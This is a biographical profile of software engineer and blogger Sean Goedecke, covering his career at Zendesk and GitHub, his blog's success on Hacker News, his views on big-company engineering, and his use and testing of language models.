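# Sean Goedecke: software engineer and writer on engineering and AI

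## Career at Zendesk and GitHub, and the first years of the blog

Sean Goedecke is an Australian software engineer, based in Melbourne, who works at GitHub and writes a personal blog. The blog's introductory page lists his main subjects as AI and the dynamics of large companies. His writing on AI is mostly about large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He builds products with these models for a living and is not an AI researcher. In 2025 his site became one of the most popular individual blogs on Hacker News, where programmers share, vote on and discuss links. He has also written a book, *Software Engineering after the Vibe Shift*, about how the industry changed after near-zero interest rates ended and engineers lost much of their bargaining power.

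Goedecke appeals to engineers partly because he is blunt about their jobs. On the podcast Fork Around And Find Out in July 2025, he described a case he had seen many times, in which a manager asks for a feature and the engineer refuses to build it as requested because the server would then take more than 200 milliseconds to respond. Goedecke thinks the engineer is wrong, at least where the delay causes no trouble elsewhere in the system, because a company employs engineers to serve the needs of the business. A reader commenting on writethatblog's interview with him, *Sean Goedecke on Technical Blogging*, praised his "no nonsense, real world perspective" on system design and found the style simple enough for someone with much less experience than the posts assume. In *Writing a tech blog people want to read*, Goedecke says a popular post needs a clear opinion about working in tech that many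 people disagree with. He finds his opinions by writing down what he is already thinking about at work, and considers a real tech job essential to the blog.

### From philosophy to Zendesk

Goedecke studied philosophy before he wrote software professionally. His entry on Stackforce, a recruiting site, appears to be copied from his LinkedIn profile. It lists an honours degree and a master's in philosophy from the University of Melbourne, plus a diploma in mathematical sciences with a focus on operations research. It also lists a month as a programming assistant at SBL Tech in mid-2016. That August he started as an intern at Zendesk, which sells customer-support software.

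Goedecke became an associate engineer in January 2017, a software engineer a year later, a senior engineer in June 2019 and a staff engineer in March 2021. He went from intern to staff engineer in a little over four and a half years. He has written little about what he built at Zendesk, but he led a project that moved the company's website for outside developers off an old application he called "gnarly". The new version used Gatsby, a tool that generates a site's pages in advance as static files.

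Staff engineer is a technical rank above senior engineer, with influence across teams but usually no direct reports. In the Staff Eng podcast's *Will Larson (Calm)* episode, the host says staff engineers are distinguished by their work setting technical direction, mentoring and sponsoring colleagues, and giving the wider organisation an engineer's view. Job ladders differ between companies: Goedecke recalled on Fork Around And Find Out that GitHub's ran from mid-level through senior and staff to principal, while Zendesk had more than one grade of staff engineer. He also observed that engineers tend to drift into generalities as they rise, and may no longer remember line by line how a system works. In *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer in 2026*, Goedecke (2026) describes the core of his job as shipping projects (getting them finished and released), exercising judgement and influencing company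 politics.

### GitHub and Copilot

Accounts of when he moved from Zendesk to GitHub differ slightly. On the podcast, he said that he left Zendesk around the start of COVID and spent about five years at each company, with a little work at tiny firms in between. The Stackforce entry dates both his departure from Zendesk and his start at GitHub to September 2021. Smashing Magazine's *Person Of The Week* (2025) also gives the year as 2021, and in *What kind of work I want (in 2025)*, Goedecke (2025) lists the move among the things that had happened to him since a post he wrote in 2021. The later date is much more likely, and he was probably remembering loosely on the podcast.

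GitHub is a website where programmers store code, track changes to it and review each other's work. By its own count, it had more than 150 million developers and over a billion repositories (which hold projects' code) and forks (copies of repositories) in August 2025. Microsoft bought the company in 2018 and left it largely independent until August 2025. That month, according to Axios' *GitHub CEO to step down* (2025), the chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, announced his departure and Microsoft chose not to replace him directly. GitHub's leadership is now part of Microsoft's CoreAI group.

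Goedecke appears to have joined GitHub one rank below the one he had just reached at Zendesk. According to Stackforce, he started as a senior engineer and became a staff engineer in March 2023, and he confirms that he went through the staff promotion process a second time. He has always worked remotely at GitHub.

His first assignments were on old and well-liked parts of the site. He worked on gists, small snippets of code or text that users can share, and for a while belonged to the team that owned GitHub's Markdown rendering engine, the software that turns lightly marked-up text into formatted pages. He found it hard to work out what the company's leaders wanted from gists, beyond a general wish for the feature to get better and for people to like it. Changing the Markdown engine meant persuading five or six long-serving senior engineers with strong opinions, whom he compared to a council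 of elders.

He then moved to Copilot, GitHub's family of AI coding tools. Copilot began as an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. It now includes coding agents, which are LLMs that read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until they signal that a task is done. *Beyond code generation* (Liffen and Holleran, 2026) presents Copilot as a tool for planning, writing code, reviewing changes and investigating problems in live systems.

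The move felt to Goedecke like going from peacetime to wartime. Executives at both GitHub and Microsoft took part in decisions, and leadership repeated in every meeting and email which projects it cared about. He described the work as exhilarating, with a learning curve that was steeper politically and organisationally than technically. In his 2025 post he wrote that he had spent two years on Copilot while its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew from a few tens of millions of dollars to more than $300 million. He has not said publicly how much of that growth came from his own work. He added that he would love to write about the experience in another five years.

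More of his work is visible in GitHub's public repositories. Some of it is on GitHub Models, a product separate from Copilot that lets developers try out language models and build them into their own software. Exceeds, a vendor of machine-written summaries of programmers' contributions, credits him with features in the product's command-line extension for managing prompts and running evaluations, which test how well a prompt performs. Such summaries help locate his work but don't measure its importance. Goedecke also mentions a change to a public component that lets automated workflows on GitHub call a language model. Someone inside the company wanted to run it on Copilot's models, and Goedecke gave the job to a coding agent because otherwise nobody would have got to it for weeks.

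The line between Goedecke's work on Copilot and the rest of his job is not entirely clear. In a 2025 post, he wrote of his two years on Copilot as finished and said only that he was working on "AI products at GitHub", the same phrase that LeadDev uses in its profile of him. But Smashing Magazine described him as working on Copilot projects in October 2025, and the summary of a podcast interview in jvt.me's *Listened to How Staff Engineers Impact Software Projects and Programmer Productivity* (2026) placed him on the Copilot team. Around May 2026 he still described himself as a staff engineer. As of 10 November 2026, he was sending out several new posts a week in his newsletter, and no title had announced a change of job, so he was very probably still at GitHub then.

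### Few caveats and a public resume

Goedecke credits graduate school in analytic philosophy with much of his prose style. He thinks analytic philosophers aim for a far more straightforward tone than writers in other liberal arts subjects, and he tries to write as clearly and casually as he can. His models among technical writers are the programmer Dan Luu and the essayist and investor Paul Graham.

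He deliberately breaks with philosophical writing on one point by leaving out most caveats. For example, he writes that companies reward pragmatic engineers without adding that this is only his experience and that every company differs. He accepts that a writer who uses no caveats at all sounds dictatorial, but he argues that constant qualification makes an article awkward to read and obscures its point. He thinks sensible readers will understand that he is speaking from experience, and that other readers would ignore the caveats anyway.

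That argument only works if readers can find out what his experience is, so he links his resume at the top of the blog and tries to be concrete about years worked or the size of a codebase. He did not want anyone to imagine he had spent thirty years across all of the FAANG companies (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google) when he had "10 years of experience across two big-but-not-quite-FAANG companies". The ten years look rounded up. He wrote this some months after his first big success in November 2024, and if the Stackforce dates are right, he had been in the industry for between eight and nine years by then. His openness also invites criticism, and he says every popular post draws a few Hacker News comments picking at the details of his career.

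He was more specific about the limits of his experience on Fork Around And Find Out. He has spent his whole career building features for software that companies sell as an online service, along with some internal infrastructure, and the Markdown engine was probably the most fundamental thing he had worked on. He has never built an operating system or a programming language. He also thinks representative experience is very hard to get in the industry, because it takes years to understand how one company works and by then the company has changed. Readers of his best-known post wrote to him that parts of it matched their jobs exactly and other parts were irrelevant to them, which he thought was fair. His advice is best read as a description of work at large software-service companies.

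Goedecke also leaves some things out on purpose, because he blogs under his real name and his colleagues read him. If a story could identify someone, he tries to make sure that it is more than five years old and involves nobody he currently works with. He avoids technical details that might reveal too much about his employer. As a result, he can say least about the growth of Copilot, the period readers would probably most like to hear about. His employer sells AI coding tools, which bears on his writing about AI. He is open about this, and in his 2025 post he joked that LLMs were the "current evil technology du jour" before saying that he had no decisive moral objection to working on them.

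### The blog before November 2024

Goedecke blogged on and off for years before his writing drew much attention. He told writethatblog about a "deeply embarrassing" LiveJournal, an early blogging service, and several abandoned attempts on Google's Blogspot. He started his current site while working at Zendesk, and chose Gatsby for it because he was moving the company's developer site to Gatsby and wanted more practice. He finds Gatsby heavy and slow to build, but has mostly resisted replacing it because he would rather write posts than tinker with the software. The site's source code is public, and Goedecke lists it among his more popular projects in *Most-starred GitHub repos*.

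Goedecke addressed an early post, *What kind of work I want* (2021), to recruiters. He wrote that he loved making existing systems faster and more reliable. He was excited by code that runs tens of thousands of times a second and was happy to be on call for it. He preferred maintenance to rewrites, wanted to work alongside junior engineers, and hoped for a manager who would actively help develop his career. He ruled out tiny startups, any work for the military, and work on gambling, predatory lending, or proof-of-work blockchains.

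He returned to the subject in the 2025 post, and the biggest change was in his attitude to maintenance. He still loved the work but no longer thought it sensible to build a career on it, because old systems, even ones that users adore, are never a company's top priority and so attract layoffs. He now wanted to work on projects that the leadership was watching. He asked only that a manager be competent and, once trust was established, tell him the truth. Goedecke judged that his values had changed only in minor ways, but the list of work he would refuse got shorter. The 2021 post excluded all defence and military work, while the 2025 post names only autonomous weapons of war and no longer lists predatory lending. He does not comment on either difference.

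Until late 2024 he published every few months. In April 2024 he wrote a practical piece for people who listen to long recordings of birdcalls and other animal noises, offering to help them use recent advances in machine learning to cut much of their listening time.

In October 2024 Goedecke published *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, the post from this period that he is proudest of. It examined a popular claim that every question to ChatGPT uses a bottle of water, presumably to cool data centres. Goedecke traced the claim through a chain of references to its original source, which, he says, did not support it. He says hardly anyone was questioning the claim at the time, and he is proud to have been one of the first. The post still gets steady traffic from Google, and people often link to it in arguments about AI and water on Reddit and Twitter.

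A month later he published a post on how he ships projects at large companies. It spread quickly, but his blog had no RSS feed, the standard way to follow a blog automatically, and he thinks he lost a few hundred subscribers as a result.

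## How the blog found its readers through Hacker News

Anyone with an account can submit a link to Hacker News. It first appears on a page of new submissions that relatively few people read, and needs a handful of early votes there to reach the front page. The ranking formula divides a link's points by a power of its age, so a link has to keep collecting votes to hold its position. Users can also flag a link they think doesn't belong, and moderators can demote it. According to Refactoring English's *The Most Popular Blogs of Hacker News in 2025*, a post by the journalist Brian Krebs quickly reached first place that year, then dropped off the front page after too many users flagged it. Users may resubmit a link that attracted little attention the first time, and several of Goedecke's biggest successes came from resubmissions.

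### The post on shipping projects

His first success came on 9 November 2024 with *How I ship projects at big tech companies*. Goedecke argues that projects don't ship by default. Left alone, they are delayed indefinitely, cancelled, or released half-finished, only to fail. In his experience, a project ships because one person makes it ship. That person understands the whole project, from how the parts fit together to what the business wants from it, and has to make shipping their top priority. Goedecke praises engineers on the team who obsess over polishing the product, but thinks it's a serious mistake for the project's leader to do the same.

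Goedecke then redefines shipping as "a social construct within a company", meaning that a project has shipped when the company's important people believe it has. Releasing the code isn't enough if the boss is unhappy with the result, and a feature that users hate and that earns nothing has still shipped if the leadership is happy. He doesn't defend this as a good way to run a company, and he tells readers who dislike it to look for an employer that really cares how happy its users are.

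Most of his practical advice follows from the definition. The project lead first has to find out why the company wants the project. For example, a feature for large corporate customers can look plain but must meet every requirement, while an executive's pet project calls for constant contact with that executive. The company's leaders know almost nothing about the technical details compared with the project lead, so they have to trust the lead's estimates and warnings. If they lose that trust, they may cancel the project, launch it quietly or give it to someone else. Goedecke thinks keeping their trust matters far more than releasing on the exact date with no bugs. A delay can even help an engineer who explains it well, much as people give more credit for fixing an outage than for preventing one.

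The rest of the post is more technical. Goedecke says the most common problem in getting a project live is a missed detail. His example is a plan to store users' documents in Memcached, a tool that keeps data in fast memory, when many of the documents are too big for it. Only someone who knows the system well can tell which of several fixes won't wreck the schedule. Even if the documents would fit, managers will hold the launch back if another team asks about it and nobody answers, because they can't judge the risk. Goedecke therefore wants the lead to keep at least 20% of their time free of coding early on, and 90 to 100% in the final days. He also advises making the scariest changes first and releasing unfinished work as early as possible behind a feature flag, a switch that hides it from ordinary users.

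The post divided its readers. The blogger jmduke wrote in *Shipping is capturing value* that it had gone viral, "drawing fury and fervor alike". Two days after it appeared, Simon Willison (2024) called it "fantastic" in *11th November 2024*, a links page on his widely read programming blog. The post also introduced Goedecke to the host of The Pragmatic Engineer, which led to a podcast interview that December, *Shipping projects at Big Tech with Sean Goedecke* (2024). The interview covered why technical skills still matter more than soft skills, a view that readers of the post could easily have missed.

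On Hacker News, one critic objected that the post was really about corporate politics, and questioned the ethics of engineers who put politics ahead of solving customers' problems. A defender replied that what makes leaders happy and what makes customers happy should converge in the long run, because otherwise the company won't last. Another commenter pointed to Boeing, which has had serious quality problems for years and will still be around for a long time. That example is a good answer to the defender but a weaker objection to Goedecke, who never claimed that the two converge. He was describing how large companies decide what counts as success, and several commenters recognised the description from their own jobs. The ethical complaint is harder to dismiss, because the post also gives advice and doesn't discuss when an engineer should refuse to give the leadership what it wants.

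### The record for 2025

Goedecke told writethatblog that he sped up to a post every few days when he realised he had an audience. He had worried about running out of ideas, but found that each post gave him new ones. He counted about ten appearances on the front page in the months after the shipping post, including one that held first place for several days, and two to three million page views. He has kept up the pace, and his newsletter's archive (2026) lists 18 new posts between 12 October and 10 November 2026.

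The best figures for 2025 come from Michael Lynch, who writes Refactoring English and ranks individual bloggers by their upvotes on Hacker News. Willison (2026) explains that Lynch keeps a list by hand to separate personal blogs from other sites. Willison came first, and Goedecke finished third with about 10,804 upvotes, nine behind Jeff Geerling, who writes and makes videos about computer hardware. Lynch counted 140 posts by Goedecke that year, 47 of which reached the front page.

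The introduction to the writethatblog interview gives different numbers: 141 posts, of which 33 "hit the top" of Hacker News. The totals differ by only one post, but 33 is well below 47. The interview doesn't define "the top", which could mean a stricter standard than the front page. More likely, someone mistook a percentage for a count, since 47 is exactly a third of 141, or about 33%. Lynch's figure is safer to use because its meaning is clear.

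### Opinion, politics and luck

Goedecke's recipe for a popular post is an opinion that many people dispute, and he also uses this standard to decide which drafts to keep. In *Blog about things you don't understand yet*, Goedecke (2026) writes that every one of his posts argues a point, and that he scraps a draft if no sensible person could disagree with it. To follow this rule, he has to find the most interesting part of his position and do enough research to defend it. Goedecke, who was a poet before he studied philosophy, compares the rule to rhyme and metre, which make a poem easier to write by narrowing the choice of the next word.

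Goedecke keeps a folder of drafts and goes over each at least once more before publishing, but he doesn't spend too long on any one idea because he can't predict which will catch on. He likes each post to make a single point, ideally in its title. He also tells other bloggers not to let AI edit their posts, because readers easily recognise the style and the edits tend to tone down whatever was most controversial.

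Lynch thinks the recipe is right but gives Goedecke too little credit. Lynch considers Goedecke's greatest strength to be explaining the politics of large companies to engineers. Most junior and mid-level developers think office politics is beneath them, so they can't understand why they don't get promoted or how their company's code got so bad. Lynch's explanation fills a gap in Goedecke's account. Plenty of people publish disputed opinions about programming and find no readers, so being disputed can't be enough. Lynch at least identifies which opinions these readers wanted.

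Luck also played a part. Goedecke's three most successful posts of 2025 all flopped when someone first submitted them, and succeeded only on the second or third try, sometimes months later. Their opinions were just as disputable the first time, so the difference was probably who happened to be looking at the new submissions. Goedecke has limited control over this, since he sometimes submits his own posts but generally leaves it to readers. Writing 140 posts gave him many chances, though about two-thirds of them missed the front page.

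### Boring systems and legible companies

Goedecke's post *Everything I know about good system design*, published on 21 June 2025, took off late. A submission to Hacker News eight weeks later, on 16 August, received 575 points and 268 comments (Hacker News, *Good system design*, 2025). The post has little to do with politics, and Goedecke worried that it would read as a boring summary. He spent more time editing it than anything else he had written.

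In *Everything I know about good system design*, Goedecke argues that good design looks underwhelming, because nothing goes wrong for a long time. He thinks the hard part is state, the information that a system stores. GitHub has an internal service that turns a PDF into a web page and stores nothing, so it can restart if it crashes. A database with a bad entry needs a person to fix it. Goedecke therefore wants as few parts of a system as possible to store information, and prefers that only one service write to each table while the others send it requests. He is wary of caches for the same reason. They save time by keeping copies of earlier results, but a copy can go out of date and cause mysterious bugs, so he thinks engineers should first try to speed up the slow operation.

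Goedecke is suspicious of impressive-looking systems because their clever parts may be making up for a bad decision, although he has worked on many whose complexity was justified. A Hacker News commenter quoted this view approvingly but warned job-hunters to forget it in interviews. The commenter had tried telling interviewers that a small app didn't need a queue, and considered saying so a mistake.

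Goedecke's most ambitious argument about companies draws on *Seeing Like a State*, by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott describes how the German state planted forests in tidy rows in the nineteenth century so that inspectors could count the trees. The new forests produced less wood and were more vulnerable to disease, but officials knew what they had, so they could plan ahead and make large trade deals. Scott calls this legibility. In *Seeing like a software company*, Goedecke argues that large software companies also give up some efficiency for legibility. Planning meetings, estimates and tickets slow engineers down, but they let executives know what every team is doing, what it has finished and what it can promise for the next quarter.

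Goedecke thinks companies accept the overhead of legibility mainly because of contracts with large corporate customers. These contracts are very profitable, but they can take many months to arrange and require the seller to promise features well in advance. He worked at Zendesk at the height of its shift towards such customers, though he says this part of the argument is somewhat outside his expertise. He gives no figures for it, and one commenter on Hacker News asked why anyone should assume leaders are right that legibility is worth the overhead.

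He also argues that companies can't survive on legible work alone. In an emergency, they pick a few trusted engineers and let them ignore the usual process for a while. Day to day, an engineer who needs a one-line change from another team may wait weeks or months for it to go through formal planning, or can ask a friend on that team to make it immediately. Goedecke calls advice about such favours "dangerous" because companies will punish engineers who talk about them publicly, even when their managers wanted the work done. Some readers reply that engineers should fix a bad process and never go around it, which he considers naive because he thinks every organisation depends on its informal side.

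Tarkhanov (2025) made a more searching criticism in *Illegible perception*, arguing that most of these processes produce only the perception of legibility. He doubted that chief executives ever look at the progress charts their teams maintain. In an addition to the post, Goedecke agreed up to a point but replied that large organisations can make an illusion real. When a company first requires teams to set formal quarterly goals, people make them up, but once promotions depend on the goals, people work towards them in earnest. This explains well how a process comes to change behaviour, but it doesn't show that executives get an accurate picture of the work. Goedecke himself calls project estimates "largely fantasy", so much of Tarkhanov's objection stands.

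### After cheap money

In *The good times in tech are over*, Goedecke attributes the industry's harsher mood to interest rates. When rates were near zero in the 2010s, investors could borrow cheaply and put a lot of money into tech companies, which hired heavily and pampered their engineers. Rates rose to around 5% in 2023, and companies suddenly needed to make money. Goedecke thinks this is enough to explain the change, with the end of the COVID boom as a contributing cause. Writing in 2025, he dismissed the idea that AI was already causing the layoffs, though he said it might take software jobs later. He told engineers that they get rewarded for furthering their executives' explicit plans, and that those who resist should expect consequences.

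This became the theme of his 111-page book, which came out in April 2025. He wrote it for people who prefer books to blogs, and he warns in the book that anyone who has read all his posts will find little new. He sells the print version at cost and gives the PDF away.

In a later post, Goedecke applied the argument to engineers who see their role as rejecting other people's code. They now face a lot of AI-generated code, some of it from managers and vice-presidents, but he blames the end of cheap money for the pressure on them to accept it. One Hacker News commenter found this very American, since mass layoffs didn't match their own experience or their friends'. Another said that good strict reviewers speed up development by stopping problems from piling up in the code. The first commenter has a point, because Goedecke writes mostly about large companies that fund themselves the American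 way and offers little evidence about anyone else.

### Abuse and audience capture

Much of the criticism Goedecke gets is crude. Commenters on Hacker News and Reddit have called him a sociopath, told him that engineers like him ruin companies, and said it must be awful to work with him. He told writethatblog that he has a hard rule against joining the comments on such sites. He prefers email, where nobody is "playing for the crowd". He still reads the threads and sometimes answers the better objections at the end of a post.

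On 2 November 2026 Goedecke published "Audience capture", a post about writers drifting towards whatever their followers reward. He opens by saying that this scares him more than anything else about writing on the internet. He has some protection, because he earns his living as an engineer and advises others in tech not to run ads or charge for posts. In early 2025 he wrote that faking controversial opinions for traffic would be neither fun nor worthwhile. But he pays for software that shows him which posts people read, and he says that hearing from readers is his main reason to keep writing. His rule of scrapping any draft that nobody could dispute also pushes him towards the kind of post he believes Hacker News readers want.

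## How he uses and tests language models

In February 2025, Goedecke described writing his own code at work with some help from an LLM. About fifteen months later, he described starting every change by asking a coding agent to make it.

### From autocomplete to agents

In early 2025, according to Goedecke's *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer*, he used Copilot's autocomplete every time he wrote code, but almost everything he accepted from it was boilerplate, such as the types of a function's arguments. In areas he knew well, like the web framework Ruby on Rails, he was confident he could do better than a model. He relied on models more in languages he knew less well. He would paste C code into a chat with OpenAI's o1 and ask whether it was idiomatic. He thought this got him to the level of a smart intern, so he made sure an expert reviewed his changes.

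He used LLMs much more freely for code that nobody would have to maintain. For one research project, he had to download public data, classify it with an LLM and approximate the classification with simple text-matching rules. LLMs wrote nearly all of the code, and he estimated that they made him two to four times faster. He probably got the most value from models as tutors, and had just learned the basics of Unity, a game engine, in a weekend with ChatGPT's help. He asked a model for help with a bug only when he was really stuck, and he tried just once, because its answers were almost always confused.

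In the Hacker News thread on *How I use LLMs as a staff engineer* (2025), another staff engineer described LLMs as terrible at idiomatic code and reported spending more time on reviews because colleagues kept trying to sneak in "LLM garbage". This is compatible with Goedecke's more positive account, because he was describing code he had requested himself, in situations he had picked, and the commenter was reviewing other people's code.

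By 2026, Goedecke was using agents even in the areas he knew best. Early agents often got stuck, so he used to watch them and step in. Current ones work too fast for that and mostly recover from their own mistakes, so he now edits once, at the end. He runs tens of sessions a day in the GitHub Copilot app and throws most of the results away. He decides in about thirty seconds whether a change is roughly what he had in mind, and reviews it properly only if it is. On a difficult task he often rejects five or six attempts, or more, before he accepts one or makes the change by hand.

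A high rejection rate is tolerable when each rejection takes half a minute. But the engineer has to recognise a bad change that quickly, which is much easier in a familiar codebase. Goedecke's routine would probably work less well for someone new to a team.

His approach to bugs has changed even more. He now pastes every bug report into a new agent session, and he says agents correctly diagnose 80% of issues on their own. He doesn't say how he arrived at that figure, so it is best treated as an impression. One of the harder bugs took about fourteen sessions. Between sessions, Goedecke searched logs and Slack messages for context, reproduced the bug himself and told agents why their theories couldn't be right. An agent finally found the cause, but he counts the find as his own because he had narrowed the search so much by then. His claim is reasonable, since an engineer who couldn't see what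 was wrong with the earlier theories might have accepted one of them.

### What he still does himself

Goedecke almost always writes his own descriptions for pull requests, the proposed code changes that colleagues review. He thinks LLMs write too much and miss the main idea. Writing the description himself also signals to reviewers that he has already read the change. He writes his own Slack messages and records of technical decisions for similar reasons. In October 2026 he made the argument more generally in "Writing is no longer proof of work", which opens with the claim that tech companies rely on writing as evidence.

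He never lets a model write his blog posts, but he runs each draft through one for feedback. Models still suggest watering down his arguments, which he accepts as part of their house style and ignores. He carefully reviews all the code he ships, though he is more lenient with tests, which he thinks now take little effort to produce. He checks user interfaces by hand because he doesn't trust agents to notice subtle problems of look and feel. In a post of 8 November 2026, he also argued that LLMs are bad at designing software that uses LLMs, which is his own line of work.

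In *Using LLMs effectively isn't about prompting*, Goedecke says the most important thing for using LLMs well is a good sense of what strong models do well and badly. That sense needs regular updating. In February 2025 he didn't use AI to find out how things worked in a large codebase, but by 2026 he thought agents answered such questions correctly almost every time. He now thinks many engineers give agents too little to do, while others trust them with sweeping changes that need careful human review.

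### The bottle of water

In his October 2024 post *Talking to ChatGPT costs 5ml of water, not 500ml*, Goedecke examined the claim that ChatGPT uses half a litre of water for every 5 to 50 responses. He traced it to *Making AI Less Thirsty*, a 2023 paper that estimated data centres' water use from estimates of their power use. The paper took its power figure, 0.004 kilowatt-hours per page of text, from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, which gave it as a rough estimate without a source.

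Goedecke then made two corrections, each of which cut the total about tenfold. First, the 2020 figure was for a page of text, but the 2023 paper applied it to a request. Half a litre therefore covered 10 to 70 pages, and he put an average conversation at one or two pages at most. Second, models had become more efficient. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. GPT-4o, the standard ChatGPT model when he wrote, ran about as fast as GPT-3.5, which many people believed had only about 20 billion. Together, the corrections reduced the estimate from 500 ml to about 5 ml.

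The second correction is weaker, because a company can also make a model faster by running it on more chips, but later work supports it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours. The GPT-3 figure is equivalent to 4 watt-hours per page, so if a typical answer is about a page long, energy use per answer has fallen roughly thirteenfold.

Goedecke later added a figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who claimed in June 2025 that the average query uses 0.3 ml of water. Goedecke attributed the gap between 0.3 ml and 5 ml to his own pessimism, Altman's generosity and better models. Much of the gap is a difference in units, since the 5 ml was for a whole conversation. He had assumed three to eight messages per conversation, which works out at 0.6 to 1.7 ml per message. Shaolei Ren, who worked on the 2023 paper, now gives a higher figure of about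 15 ml for an average chatbot prompt, counting water used away from the data centre.

Goedecke was less careful with one of his examples, a September 2024 Washington Post article that put the water use of a single 100-word email at 519 ml. That is a much bigger claim than the one he traced. Masley explains in *I might have found the specific way the "bottle of water per prompt" statistic went wrong* that Ren calculated the Post's numbers separately, for GPT-4. Masley thinks they were roughly 50 to 250 times too high. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, hauntsaninja (2025), an OpenAI employee, checked the Post's electricity estimate against OpenAI's prices. OpenAI charged at most about a tenth of a cent to generate an email that long, which is less than that much electricity would cost almost anywhere.

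Goedecke left training out of his discussion of AI's water use. He noted that training uses far more water and said that critics of AI's environmental impact should concentrate on it.

### Small experiments

Goedecke also builds small projects to see what models can do. In August 2025 he tried to train the strongest model he could in five minutes on his MacBook Pro, and talked to GPT-5 to get started. A larger model can learn more complicated patterns but gets through less text in that time. His best model had about 1.8 million parameters, roughly a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-3. It trained on about 20 million tokens (short chunks of text) from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories that larger models generated for experiments like this.

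The next month he launched Endless Wiki, an open-ended encyclopaedia written by an LLM. It grew to more than 62,000 pages, with over 200,000 links between them. He was very happy with it.

His 2026 projects are closer to practical tools. One, deckard, tries to detect AI-written text and runs locally in the browser. In September 2026 he wrote that Pangram, which he called the only serious product of this kind, was excellent but desperately needed competition. A second project, system-one, turns any open LLM into a fast classifier. An LLM normally runs its whole network once for each token of an answer. With system-one, it answers a batch of questions in a single run, which saves a lot of computation but prevents the model from reasoning in writing before it answers.

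### Two replies to research

When Goedecke disagrees with a piece of AI research, he tends to rerun a small part of it, as he did in June 2025 with Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. Apple's researchers tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. The best known is Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

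Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on the moderately hard ones, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles became too hard, the reasoning models wrote less, though they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle barely helped. Many people online concluded that these models don't really reason.

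Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that puzzles were a poor test. AI companies train reasoning models on maths and code, and the solution to Tower of Hanoi appears many times in the training data, so it was unsurprising that supplying it again made little difference. He tried some of Apple's prompts on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning users can read. Given ten disks, R1 calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, described listing them all by hand as impossible, and began looking for a shortcut. Goedecke concluded that the small puzzles tested whether a model could follow the steps, while the large ones tested whether it could find a way to avoid them.

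He also argued that failing after hundreds of steps doesn't show that a model can't reason. Plenty of people who can reason would lose patience or make a mistake in a thousand moves of Tower of Hanoi.

This last argument is his best. The R1 test has a serious gap, which readers on Reddit pointed out and Goedecke acknowledged at the end of the post. On some other puzzles, models failed on solutions that needed far fewer steps, so his explanation can't account for those failures. He had also looked at only one model's reasoning, and said he would concede the point if others behaved differently.

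Other practitioners also had doubts about the paper. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the paper resembled the many trick questions that expose failings in LLMs, but was more thorough. Shin (2025), in a review also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, criticised Apple's definitions of difficulty but found the implications for reliability troubling. Goedecke's reply doesn't remove that worry, because someone who needs all 1,023 moves is no better off if the model gave up than if it tried and failed. Goedecke does note that a model could write a short program to produce them.

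His second reply, "LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights", came out on 2 November 2026, within about a day of the research it answered. Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues had reported that GPT-6 Astra could directly read and write a neural network's weights, which are most of its parameters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) lists their main results. From the weights alone, Astra named the game a small network had learned to play. It also raised a small language model's maths score from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights.

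His main evidence was a heatmap of network weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, explains that each game network receives several ten-by-ten grids, which show where the player, the obstacles and other kinds of object are. Each cell has 32 weights leading out of it. Goedecke used a few lines of code to measure the overall size of each cell's weights and plotted the results. The paddle in Breakout shows up as a row along the bottom, and the maze in Pac-Man is easy to spot. If nothing ever appears in a cell during training, its weights stay small, so the heatmap is close to a record of where objects have been.

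Goworek and colleagues found that Astra inferred only a little more than the heatmap showed. They trained networks on three games that weren't in the original study, and Astra reliably worked out the layout but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. This supports Goedecke's view that the results were less mysterious than they looked. But Goedecke had a plotting program, while Astra had no tools and only a list of about 17,000 numbers, in which few people could find a maze.

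The heatmap is irrelevant to the other half of his title, about writing weights. In the original study, Astra wrote a Breakout network in a single reply, and the network scored 517. Goworek and colleagues got 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. They concluded that Astra designs a strategy as a program would and then translates it into weights. This works much less well without simple rules to translate. Astra's networks identified about 50% of handwritten digits correctly, against 82% for a method that just compares each image with the average image of each digit. Goworek and colleagues still found the results exciting, since a model doesn't have to be superhuman to take over some of the repetitive work of inspecting networks.

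### An employer that sells the tools

Goedecke's accounts of his work are useful because he gives details that others can compare with their own experience. But they come from one engineer with no control group, and the Copilot tools he uses every day are his employer's products. In a February 2025 footnote, he disclosed that he worked for GitHub and had spent a year working directly on Copilot. The 2026 account has no such footnote, although the resume on his blog lists his employer.

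Goedecke's writing doesn't read like advertising. He reports rejecting most of what agents produce, and in June 2025 he published a post called "AI coding agents are already commoditized", a claim that doesn't help a company sell them. His job could still influence him in subtler ways. Someone who builds AI tools all day, among colleagues who do the same, may learn to get more out of them than most engineers would and may more easily believe they are worth having.

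Goedecke was most direct about this conflict in *Is using AI wrong?*, a review of popular arguments against AI. Near the start, he says that he uses AI, works for a company that builds AI tools, and shares much of the scepticism. He thinks the two strongest arguments are that AI may destroy the livelihoods of many creative people, which is unfair because companies trained it on their work, and that it uses a lot of energy, which is bad if people should be using less energy in general. He doesn't think either argument justifies how vehement the backlash has been, and attributes much of that vehemence to dislike of the tech industry.

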